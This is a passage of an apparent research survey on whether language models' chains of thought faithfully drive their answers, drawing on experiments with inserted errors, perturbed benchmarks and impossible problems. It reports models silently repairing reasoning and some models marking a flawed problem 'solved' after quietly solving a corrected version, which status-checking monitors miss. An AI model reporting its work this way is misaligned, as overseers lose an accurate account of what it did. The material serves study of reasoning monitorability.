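The formulas also imply that every output that fails only on causal influence (κ = 0, χ = 1) is a visible repair. If κ = 0, the new reasoning has returned to the model's original stance, which differs from that of the inserted text. χ can then be 1 only if the model named the flaw. Under Han and colleagues' formula, a change in the reasoning is enough to make κ = 1, yet they describe these failures as cases where the reasoning may change without the answer following. They attribute 54 percent of unfaithful outputs in mathematics to missing causal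 influence, so this could affect the scores considerably.

Their appendix doesn't make clear how they meant to treat this case. It shows a judge model's labels for a problem about the shortest distance. In the ordinary run, every part supports option A. In the second run, the inserted reasoning supports C, but the model then writes that the question asks for the distance, not its square, and returns to A. The appendix doesn't report a score for this pair, but the formula gives κ = 0.

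Elsewhere, the appendix gives a "self-correction" as an example of a faithful response. The question is when a confession is inadmissible. The inserted reasoning supports C, but Magistral-Small points out the flaw and answers A. The appendix doesn't show the model's original answer. Under the formula, the response can be faithful only if the original run supported an answer other than A, or if the judge decided that the new reasoning, which wavers between several options, did not settle on A. The example at least suggests that Han and colleagues consider visible self-correction faithful in principle.

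κ is meant to verify that the intervention had any effect. A sentence such as "Wait, 20 − 8 is 12" is an effect, because the model would have had no reason to write it without the inserted error. Counting an explicit correction as causal influence would fit this purpose better than comparing stances alone.

### Judging the whole text, including the repair

Whether R and Q conflict depends on which text R is based on. If R is based on the inserted text alone, it is 24. If it is based on the finished chain, "14 left. Wait, 20 − 8 is 12. 12 + 10 = 22", it is 22, the same as Q. A test could therefore check whether the answer follows from everything in the model's context when it answered, including its own corrections.

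Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, insert wrong numbers into correct solutions. They count the reasoning as faithful if the model visibly corrects the error, and as unfaithful if it reaches the right answer without acknowledging the error. They argue that when a model points out an error and then gives a plausible, complete correction, this is no evidence of unfaithfulness.

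Barez and colleagues object to silent correction for a similar reason. In their example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. A reader who followed the written steps literally would not reach the model's answer. Barez and colleagues list this as a failure of causal relevance, completeness and soundness, though not necessarily of causal dependence, because the wrong step may still have helped the model reach its conclusion. If the model had written "that should be 13", a reader could follow every line to the answer. But their negation test for causal relevance, applied one line at a time, would penalise this visible correction too, because the answer is the same with or without the wrong line.

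*GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that judges each reasoning step against a source text. When a model corrects itself, the benchmark counts the corrective step as faithful but keeps the earlier errors on record. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 percent still reached the right answer, some because the model corrected itself and others because it used memorised knowledge. The step labels show whether a chain contains errors, but judging whether the answer follows from the chain also requires knowing which errors the model withdrew.

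Judging the whole text requires reliably distinguishing visible from silent repair, which automated judges have trouble doing. Jia and Mu used four different instructions for the judge on the same 15,336 continuations, all of which had avoided error propagation, and the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent. Two human annotators working independently on 500 continuations, however, agreed on 97.4 percent of the labels. Their consensus was closest to the judge instruction with the strictest standard for what counts as a correction. The distinction is therefore usable, but a reported rate of visible repair means little unless the standard is known.

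Some cases are borderline even for a careful reader. Aravindan and Kejriwal describe a Mistral model whose response began with a statement that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, but never identified the error. A monitor could tell from this response that something might be wrong, but not where.

A more serious problem is that a written correction may not cause the answer. A model could recognise the familiar pencil problem, settle on 22, and then write a correction that leads there, and the text would still be coherent. An experimenter could check by editing the correction, for instance to "Wait, 20 − 8 is 13", and seeing whether the answer becomes 23. But a good reasoner would correct that line too, so this test has the same conflict between following the reasoning and answering correctly. Removing steps, or using questions with several right answers, avoids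 this conflict.

### Judging by who wrote the step

The source of the change resolves the conflict differently, because it determines which answer is correct. If the teacher had the authority to change the 8 to a 6, the correct value of Q becomes 24, which is also what the chain implies. Otherwise, the correct value stays at 22.

This doesn't help with arithmetic errors, which are wrong whoever wrote them. It also doesn't help a model decide what to do with its own steps, which may be honest mistakes.

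Editing experiments also usually hide the source of the inserted text. The experimenter places the error where the model's own reasoning belongs, so the only indication of its source is false. GPT-5.1, one of the closed models that took inserted reasoning for the user's, often criticised it, which was not wrong if a model should treat reasoning according to its source. Han and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.1 correctly identified the error, but its criticism broke the assumption that the model was reasoning from the inserted premise, and they excluded the closed models from their main comparison.

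A developer who wants models to use provenance therefore needs rules about who may change what and software that reliably labels edits. Later experiments test whether models obey edits of this kind. Even when no authority can settle the matter, provenance can be evidence of how likely a step is to be right.

### Weighing how reliable each source is

Suppose a step in the chain is right with probability s. The model derives the same result again from the question, and this second derivation is right with probability d. The two disagree. Assume that their errors are independent and that exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the step is then

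s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)d].

If steps are right 98 percent of the time and re-derivations 90 percent of the time, the chance that only the step is right is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, and the chance that only the re-derivation is right is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. When the two disagree, the step therefore has about an 84 percent chance of being right, and the model should keep it. If steps are right only 80 percent of the time, those chances become 0.08 and 0.18. The re-derivation then has about a 69 percent chance of being right, and the model should use it instead of the step.

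The best policy thus depends on how often somebody corrupts the steps. Suppose the model's own steps are right 98 percent of the time and corrupted steps are always wrong. Then s falls to the break-even point of 90 percent when about 8 percent of steps are corrupted. The model should trust the step if corruption is rarer than that, and trust the re-derivation if it is more common.

If an experiment inserts an error into every chain, the tested step is always wrong, so the best policy is always to distrust it. A model that followed the same policy in ordinary use would replace steps that are 98 percent reliable with re-derivations that are 90 percent reliable. Despite excellent results in the experiment, it would make five times as many mistakes in ordinary use as it would by trusting those steps. A model that follows some inserted errors may be applying a policy that suits its normal work,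 so we can't tell from the rate of error propagation alone whether a model has good judgement or is gullible.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because a model that misreads a question once may misread it again. But shared errors strengthen the preference for the same source, because they reduce the cases where only one source is wrong by the same amount for each source. In the first example, if both sources are wrong together 1 percent of the time, instead of the 0.2 percent that independence implies, the probability that the step is right rises from 84 to 90 percent.

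Independence matters more when the model checks repeatedly. If two independent re-derivations agree and contradict the step that was 98 percent likely to be right, they are at least 62 percent likely to be right, so a second check can reverse the conclusion drawn from the first. Two attempts by the same model probably share some errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Many errors are also much easier to check than these figures suggest. A capable model can redo 20 − 8, or reread the 8 in the question, almost perfectly. If the check is right 99.9 percent of the time and the original step 98 percent of the time, the check is right in about 95 percent of the cases where they disagree. The model should therefore reject both errors in the pencil chain, unless someone with authority changed the number. Steps are harder to judge when checking them would take as much work as writing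 them did, or when they came from a source the model can't consult again.

Some evidence suggests that models already adjust in this direction. Yee and colleagues randomly replaced ten non-digit characters in the text before an inserted error, which left the reasoning intact but suggested that the text was unreliable. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered from the error more often. GPT-4 named the error in more of its recoveries and recovered silently less often, while the increase in the other two models came from silent recoveries. A prompt telling the models to notice and fix mistakes had a smaller effect on total recoveries, with no detectable change for Llama 3, but it increased recoveries that named the error in all three models.

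Yee and colleagues also varied the evidence for the right value, but only for GPT-4. It recovered most often when the wrong number contradicted one stated earlier, less often when the error was in a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. A model that weighed the evidence would show roughly this pattern, but these are old models and the experiments don't show that they calculate anything like the formula.

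Weighing the evidence determines which value the model should use, but a model can weigh it well and still switch to 12 without saying so. Under the whole-text standard, it should also write down the switch, and provenance determines whose changes to the facts count. Each approach covers something the others omit, so they work better as parts of one specification than as alternatives. Under that specification, a model would be free to reject a step, but its answer would have to follow from the corrected chain.

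### What the impossibility proofs cover

Several formal results do not prove that the two demands can never be reconciled, though they sound as if they do. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of input features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. In their example, a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed can reverse which one matters more to the model. A faithful ranking must then reverse too, a stable ranking must stay the same, and a complete ranking must put one feature above the other, so no ranking can meet all three requirements. Allowing the ranking to report a tie removes the contradiction.

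"Stable" here means that the explanation stays the same across retrained models. The pencil problem is about whether a single model's answer stays the same after an edit to its reasoning. The theorem doesn't involve written reasoning, inserted errors or a correct answer, so it neither proves the conflict nor rules out a solution.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four conditions can't all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. Stability is not one of these conditions. An explanation is completely faithful if it describes the system's whole behaviour and distinguishes that system from every other. A chain of thought explains only one answer, and none of the tests above requires it to be completely faithful in this sense.

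Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, treat stability as a complement to faithfulness. Two of their axioms are that feature explanations should change little when the input changes slightly, and that duplicated information, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, should not distort the explanation. These axioms concern harmless changes, where following the reasoning and answering correctly don't conflict.

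*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) criticises the habit of refuting explanation methods with single counterexamples. It argues that if one failure is enough to make a method unfaithful, practically every method will fail, and researchers will learn little from each new refutation. The slip in the pencil chain is a counterexample of this sort to the rule that a model must follow every step it has written. A model can break that rule and still depend on most of its reasoning.

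## Experiments that change the question

When an experimenter edits the question and the model writes a new chain of thought, following the reasoning no longer conflicts with answering correctly, and scoring is simpler. But some edits leave the question without a correct answer, which the model should point out.

### Testing without an answer key

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output is. In *metamorphic testing*, they run the program on two related inputs and check whether the outputs have the right relationship. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search engine. A search for "software" should return more results than a search for "software testing", and a tester can check this without knowing how many pages either search should find. If f edits the input x and g gives the expected effect on the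 output, the program P passes if P(f(x)) = g(P(x)). For a harmless edit, g leaves the output unchanged.

Somebody still has to choose g correctly, and Racharak and colleagues choose it incorrectly in one of their examples. They change "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about finding penguins in Miami, and their formula then requires the opposite answer. But the two phrases mean much the same, so the answer to both questions is no, and a model that understands the double negative fails the test.

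Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the method to language models with a tool called CheckList. Its *invariance tests* make edits that should not change the output, and its *directional expectation tests* make edits that should move it in a known direction. They ran both on Google's commercial sentiment-rating service. Swapping one place name for another changed the rating in 20.8 percent of cases. When they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, the service rated 34.6 percent of them as noticeably more positive.

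CheckList also shows that one kind of edit can call for opposite responses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models, BERT and RoBERTa, that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing a name in both questions should not change the verdict, but it changed BERT's in 11.8 percent of cases and RoBERTa's in 9.4 percent. If the name changes in only one question, the two are no longer duplicates, which BERT missed in 35.1 percent of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1 percent.

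Word order caused even more trouble. RoBERTa failed every item in a test where swapping two names leaves the meaning unchanged, treating "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" as different questions. It also failed every item in a test where the swap does change the meaning, treating "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as the same question.

Researchers can also make small edits to a test item that change its right answer, which produces a group of nearly identical items called a *contrast set*. The benchmark *DS-1000* (2022) tested Codex-002, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on edited data-science programming problems. The model's accuracy fell by 9.0 percent when the edits changed the correct program and by 3.4 percent when they didn't.

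### New numbers and new wording

In 2024, researchers began rewriting mathematics benchmarks as templates, much as the formula 30 − L covers every version of the pencil problem. GSM-Symbolic did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and Functional MATH for MATH, which contains problems from American high-school competitions. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models tested on Functional MATH, of which GPT-4 was the best, scored 58 to 80 percent lower on the rewritten problems than on the originals.

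That failure had mostly disappeared by early 2025. Huang and colleagues had twelve doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest MATH problems so that the answer changed but the original method still worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 95.0 percent on the edited versions, and most of the 18 models tested lost only a few points.

A small older model, MetaMath-13B, shows why new numbers had caused such large losses. It had apparently memorised much of what it seemed able to solve. Its score on problems from MATH's training portion fell from 32 to 7 percent after the edits, while its score on problems from the test portion went from 5 to 8 percent.

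Changes of wording still cause errors in small models. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote questions in emotional language and measured how much accuracy fell. The average loss was 6.4 percent for disgust, 5.2 percent for fear and 1.9 percent for joy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified 1,866 mathematics failures from four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In 49 percent, the emotional text had softened a constraint or led the model to reinterpret it, so that the model ignored someone's initial savings, for instance. In another 30 percent, the emotional language distracted the model from a key number.

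The softened constraints are hard to interpret. If the rewrite made a constraint vaguer, the edit wasn't harmless, and the model may have answered the new text reasonably. The rewriting tool introduced mathematical errors in only 0.12 percent of cases, but it can make a constraint vaguer without introducing such an error.

### Irrelevant facts

GSM-IC, from 2023, added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. GSM-Symbolic later made a similar change, adding clauses that a competent reader should ignore. Qu and Gomes (2026) report in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* that these clauses reduced language models' accuracy by up to 65 percent.

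An added clause also makes the problem longer and often adds a number, and either could cause errors by itself. To control for this, Qu and Gomes wrote one set of problems with tempting clauses and another with neutral descriptions of the same length containing the same numbers. If accuracy falls more on the first set, length and extra numbers can't explain the difference.

The number of distractions also matters. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports tests with 1 to 15 irrelevant facts per problem. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta, a model from xAI, got 43 percent of the steps right with one irrelevant fact and 19 percent with 15. Accuracy fell faster on problems with more steps.

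The largest recent experiment, reported in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Each problem had two versions, one with an irrelevant passage, typically of 37 words, and one without. Every model answered each version ten times, and five of those times it was asked for an explanation. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average and by 27.3 points in the worst-affected model. Thirty-seven models did worse with it, and the accuracy of the other, Claude Sonnet 4, hardly changed.

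Models that reason by default fell from 66.5 to 55.1 percent accuracy, losing about a sixth of their correct answers. The five models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3 to 30.4 percent, losing almost a third. Reasoning may therefore help somewhat, though it clearly doesn't solve the problem. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the two groups lost about the same number of percentage points.

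Someone reading the chain of thought would have had little warning that the answer was wrong. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, adding the passage reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9 to 45.9 percent. But the final answer still followed from the written reasoning in 84.6 percent of responses, compared with 85.9 percent without the passage. Because the models mostly reasoned their way to the wrong answer, checking only whether the answer follows from the chain would not detect the drop in correct reasoning.

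Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the question. People usually mention a fact because it matters, and in a school problem nearly every stated fact does. Suppose the pencil question adds that three of the new pencils are broken. An experimenter might call this irrelevant, since a broken pencil is still a pencil, and expect 22. A teacher counting the pencils she can hand out would say 19. Saying that three of the new pencils are blue would avoid this ambiguity, but it would probably distract fewer models. The details that distract models most are often the ones that are easiest to defend as relevant, so a large fall in accuracy may partly reflect disagreement about what the question means.

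This objection is probably weaker for Akimitsu's problems than for everyday stories, because each problem sets out a formal economic model with a single verified answer. But this is hard for outsiders to check, because Akimitsu designed the passages to look relevant and shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data.

Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity before they test a model. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) work out the answer to each of their harder problems under every alternative reading. They discard a problem if a different reading would change the answer by more than a third of the grading margin. A model can also deal with the ambiguity by stating its assumption, for example "22, counting the broken ones".

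### Small edits that need a new method

Changing a number in a problem often leaves the solution method intact. Huang and colleagues also wanted edits that look just as small but make the original method fail, so they had annotators write a second, harder version of each of the 279 problems. The table gives the percentage each model solved.

| Model | Original | Edited, same method | Edited, new method |
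|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the harder version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then have the middle seat, which happens in two of the six possible seating orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new condition correctly, but then reduced it to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

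The edited problems are also harder, so the fall in the last column reflects both this failure and the added difficulty. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues inspected errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version. From 20 such errors, they estimated that a memorised method caused 40 percent of o1-mini's mistakes and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These samples are small, and a person had to judge the cause of each error.

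For most models, fewer than a tenth of the errors on the harder problems repeated the original answer. Checking only whether the answer had changed would therefore have missed most of these models' errors.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This helped nearly every model when the old method still applied. When it didn't, the example supplied useful mathematics for some problems and misled the model on others, and most models gained less than five percent overall.

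These models are now old, and the unedited problems have become too easy for comparing newer models. The testing company Vals AI has retired its test on 500 MATH problems, and its *MATH 500* (2026) page lists a top score of 96.4 percent in January 2026. High scores on the unedited problems don't show whether a model notices that an edit has made the usual method wrong, since o1-mini also scored 94 percent on them.

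Famous puzzles can test the same ability with less mathematics, because an edit can make them trivial. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday. The traditional solution is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) changes the day he leaves to Monday, which removes the need for a trick, so a model whose answer still relies on the horse is answering the original riddle.

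*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The best of the 11 models tested were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, usually because they reproduced the well-known solution. Prompts that asked for structured thinking narrowed the gap but did not close it.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed its puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the old solution after a puzzle was edited. A high failure rate on puzzles chosen this way shows that models make this mistake, but it overstates how often they would make it on randomly chosen edits.

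### When the question has no right answer

Suppose the experimenter deletes the 8, so the class "loses some pencils". A model that still answers 22 shows invariance, and one that now answers 25 shows sensitivity, but neither answer is justified. The model should respond that the number lost is missing, or answer "30 minus the number lost".

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow logically from the premises P. A sound question has exactly one such answer. Deleting an essential premise leaves a set that doesn't contain exactly one answer, and for the pencils the set is empty, because no particular number follows. If the premises instead include both that the class lost 8 pencils and that it never lost any, 22 and 30 both count as answers, because in classical logic every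 statement follows from a contradiction. Invariance and sensitivity compare one answer with another, but neither edited question has a single correct answer to compare.

A logic solver can distinguish these cases. It adds the claim "the class has 22 pencils" to the premises and checks whether they can all be true together, then does the same with the claim's negation. If only the claim is consistent with the premises, 22 is correct. If both are consistent with them, the premises don't determine the answer, and if neither is, the premises contradict each other. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small model that uses a solver this way. In one example, the model found that neither a hypothesis nor its negation was possible, checked the premises on their own, and reported the contradiction.

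Most models don't have a solver, and in early 2025 many of them answered problems that lacked a necessary number. Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. GPT-4o pointed out the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the missing number, in 46.9 percent of cases. Among models trained to reason at length, o1 did so in 55.7 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in only 16.5 percent. DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens on the original problems to 3,246 on the incomplete ones. Reasoning models often noticed the gap early, then kept returning to the question and guessing what the user meant.

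Obvious gaps were easier to detect. When Fan and colleagues paired a story about cookies with a question about pencils, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the mismatch in 84.3 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 96.3 percent.

Models are also less likely to object when an invented fact supplies the missing information. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to the questions in GSM8K problems. Some premises were useless for the calculation, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". Others supplied a usable number, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". With the first premise, a model answered that the problem contained no financial information, but with the second, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment.

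The same thing happened in all four models Madiraju tested. For premises about a person in the problem, the smallest model, with about two billion parameters, described the question as unanswerable in 85 percent of cases when the premise was useless and 55 percent when it was usable. For the largest, with 26 billion, the rates were 91 and 79 percent.

Madiraju acknowledges that accepting the $3 is a legitimate response. Someone who says "given that" is usually asking what would follow, and nobody told the models to reject facts introduced in the question. Accepting the premise is riskier if it came from a tool or a retrieved document, because the model shouldn't take claims from those sources as given. In a related test, some models also wrote that a source passage stated the invented fact, which is wrong even if the question was hypothetical.

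### Impossible problems and current models

Flaws are harder to find in advanced mathematics. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 99 problems that mathematicians submitted to a benchmark and reviewers rejected as ill-posed. Some contained contradictions, and others lacked necessary assumptions or had no unique answer. A model got credit only if it diagnosed the flaw. GLM-5, an open-weight model, did best with 49.5 percent, followed by several models near 43 percent, including GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6 percent.

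Finding flaws was a different ability from solving problems. The open-weight models GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B solved 9.6 and 8.0 percent of the benchmark's hardest sound problems, but Qwen3-235B diagnosed only 2.7 percent of the flawed ones. All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, so the scores don't describe the best current systems.

A model asked to prove a false statement can also prove a slightly different one without saying so. BrokenArXiv, a test described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), asks models to prove claims that are false in light of a recent paper. A model gets no points for claiming to have proved the original statement and one point if it silently repairs the statement first, for example by adding an assumption and calling it standard. Some of these repairs are so slight that the new claim still contradicts the paper.

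A test of only false statements also rewards a model for doubting everything. The evaluation in *Euston* (2026) therefore uses 200 true and 200 false statements, so a model that rejects all of them scores 50 percent.

Yang and Wang use this kind of control to test the newest models. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each made up of a valid problem and a version with one fact changed to make it physically impossible. They verified every answer with two independent numerical methods. They didn't warn the models that a problem might be flawed, but they required each response to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

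In one pair of problems, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The load makes the left end rise by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees, while the flawed version gives a reading of 2.84 mm downward. GPT-6-Astra reported that it could not solve the flawed problem and explained the contradiction. Claude Fable 5.1 also explained it, but then ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

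Three of the 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol, rejected all 30 flawed problems. Older or smaller models did far worse, with Claude Opus 4.8 rejecting 7 and Sonnet 5 rejecting 3. Weak engineering doesn't fully explain these low scores, since GPT-5.5 solved fewer of a separate set of valid problems than Opus 4.8 did (16 of 25, against 19) but rejected 28 flawed ones. Excluding one open-weight model that often refused to do the calculation, the models named the planted flaw in 275 of 279 rejections, so they weren't rejecting problems merely out of caution.

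The strongest models of autumn 2026 can reliably detect impossible premises, at least in these five families of problems. Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed 12 of their 90 flawed problems. They stated the flaw in all 12 responses, but in 11 they solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as solved. A person reading the whole response would see the repair, but software that reads only the status would miss it. In five cases the structured answer also left out the repair, which appeared only in the prose. Eight of the 12 were beam problems, where an engineer might also decide that the gauge was faulty.

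These three models still show the older failure of missing the flaw altogether. On 20 simpler pairs, they failed to reject 23 of 60 flawed problems and stated the flaw in only 11 of those 23 responses.

Yang and Wang then tested whether the available statuses had limited the models. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name and explain any defect. The table shows the number of problems before and after the change, from runs over the same period. A usage limit ended the Sonnet 5 run early.

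| Model | Pairs | Flawed version rejected | Valid version solved | Both handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Much of the earlier failure therefore depended on how the models could report a flaw. The new format may also have prompted them to look for one, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses. Three models reported more flaws but solved fewer valid problems, and Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse overall.

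Madiraju found a larger drop in performance when he told his smallest model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8 to 39.2 percent, and it correctly rejected only 5 percent of contradictory questions, down from 30 percent.

Opus 5's starting score of 12 was surprisingly low, because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three runs with the same prompt shortly before. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or whether Opus 5 varies more than those three runs had shown.

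## Experiments that reword or pad the model's reasoning

An experimenter can reword a model's chain of thought, shuffle its steps or pad it with irrelevant text without changing the question. The right answer stays the same, so a good reasoner should still reach it. Von Recum and colleagues tested this with 2.9 million continuations of altered chains.

### Seven edits to nine models

They used nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only problems that all nine had solved, which left 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning of its own, wrote four of the seven edits. It added a correct step, a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, or paraphrased the whole chain so far. The other three edits garbled a step with random characters, or replaced it with a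 paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic.

The table averages the nine models' scores on the maths problems. The scores count individual continuations, so they differ from the five-out-of-eight criterion.

| Edit | Intended as | Correct, edit at 10% of chain | Correct, edit at 90% | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | Benign | 96.0% | 98.5% | +6% |
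| Paraphrase of the chain so far | Benign | 86.5% | 96.3% | −37% |
| Random characters | Neutral | 93.0% | 96.7% | +18% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | Neutral | 90.7% | 92.3% | +158% |
| Wrong step | Adversarial | 95.3% | 98.1% | +16% |
| Invented fact | Adversarial | 96.1% | 98.1% | +20% |
| Opening of an unrelated chain | Adversarial | 86.2% | 93.5% | +35% |

Models usually recovered from changes to their reasoning. None of the seven conditions let the model simply continue its unaltered reasoning, so the correct-step condition is the closest to a control. Compared with it, wrong steps and invented facts did almost no harm, while a paraphrase meant to keep the meaning lowered accuracy by nearly ten points. The unrelated opening seems to do as much harm, but much of that drop comes from one model, EXAONE-Deep-32B, which got only 48.7 percent right after an early unrelated opening, while the other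 eight averaged 91 percent.

Early edits generally did more damage than late ones, with some exceptions. For example, QwQ-32B did worse when a Wikipedia paragraph was added late in its reasoning (76.5 percent) than when it was added early (84.7 percent).

The smallest model did worst, though the edits explain only part of this. Even after an early correct step, it reached the right answer in only 65 percent of continuations on logic problems, compared with 57 percent after an early wrong step, so it had probably solved many of these problems by luck originally. Larger models stayed accurate even after repeated errors. After five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of its own reasoning, QwQ-32B still got 99.1 percent of logic answers right, compared with 45.6 percent for the smallest model.

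Von Recum and colleagues also let one model finish another's altered chain. QwQ-32B passed the five-out-of-eight criterion on 97.1 percent of problems when it took over from the smallest model. The smallest model passed on 67.1 percent when it took over from QwQ-32B. Recovery therefore depends much more on which model continues the chain than on which one started it.

The last column of the table shows how much longer the models' reasoning became, which accuracy doesn't measure. The median model's chains became more than two and a half times as long after an irrelevant paragraph, such as one about the American Civil War in a problem about two-digit numbers. A false statement about the problem itself added only about a fifth. The Civil War paragraph should be easy to ignore, and one model did write that the text was about slavery and that it should refocus.

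### Why paraphrase did so much harm

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the harm from paraphrasing to the loss of expressed doubt. They had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit suggested that the earlier reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. In unaltered chains, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose after the other edits, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It was 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in the model's continuations. In their example, the original chain includes "Hmm" and a question about whether there is a simpler way, while the paraphrase reads like a textbook solution. The model then seems to continue in the same confident style, checking less and stopping sooner.

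The results for individual models complicate this account. The accuracy figures below are for maths problems with the edit made 10 percent of the way through the chain, and the length changes are averages over all five edit positions.

| Model | Correct after another model's step | Correct after paraphrase | Change in length after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | −37% |
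| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | −61% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | +238% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | −62% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | +331% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | −35% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | −44% |

Three models lost almost no accuracy. Nemotron did lose accuracy, as did all five R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating chains of reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The results split the same way on the science problems. The weakness may come from certain training methods more than from reasoning models in general. Imitation could plausibly make good reasoning depend on a particular writing style, but the experiment doesn't test this.

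Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the loss on its own either. QwQ-32B's chains shrank more than those of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, yet only R1-Distill-Qwen-32B became less accurate. Nemotron's chains grew to more than three times their original length while its accuracy fell by 19 points. Phi-4's extra length is little evidence about paraphrase, because its chains grew by more than 300 percent after every edit, even when the edit was a correct step. The paper describes a reduction in length of about 60 percent as typical, but in its full results only three of the nine models come close to that.

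GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases from each domain with the originals and judged 93 percent of the maths ones and 98 percent of the science ones equivalent. A 2 percent rate of faulty paraphrases is far too low to explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did 21 points worse on science problems after an early paraphrase than after a correct step.

Two other differences are harder to rule out. Paraphrase replaced all of the model's own text, while every other edit changed or added a single step. The paraphrases also came from a model that doesn't reason at length, so their style may have signalled that long reasoning was over. A single correct step from that same model did little harm, so a small amount of foreign text isn't enough to cause the problem. The study lacks three controls that could separate the explanations: paraphrasing only one step, having each reasoning model rewrite its own chain, and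 paraphrasing everything but keeping each expression of doubt.

Von Recum and colleagues partly tested the doubt explanation by adding the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. This raised the share of problems that met the five-out-of-eight criterion by 3.0 points after an early paraphrase, 0.2 points after a late one, and 20.5 points after an early unrelated opening. "Wait" seems to help most when the reasoning has gone off topic. It's a weak test of paraphrase, though, since one word doesn't restore all the doubts that the rewriting removed.

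### Is doubt only a matter of wording?

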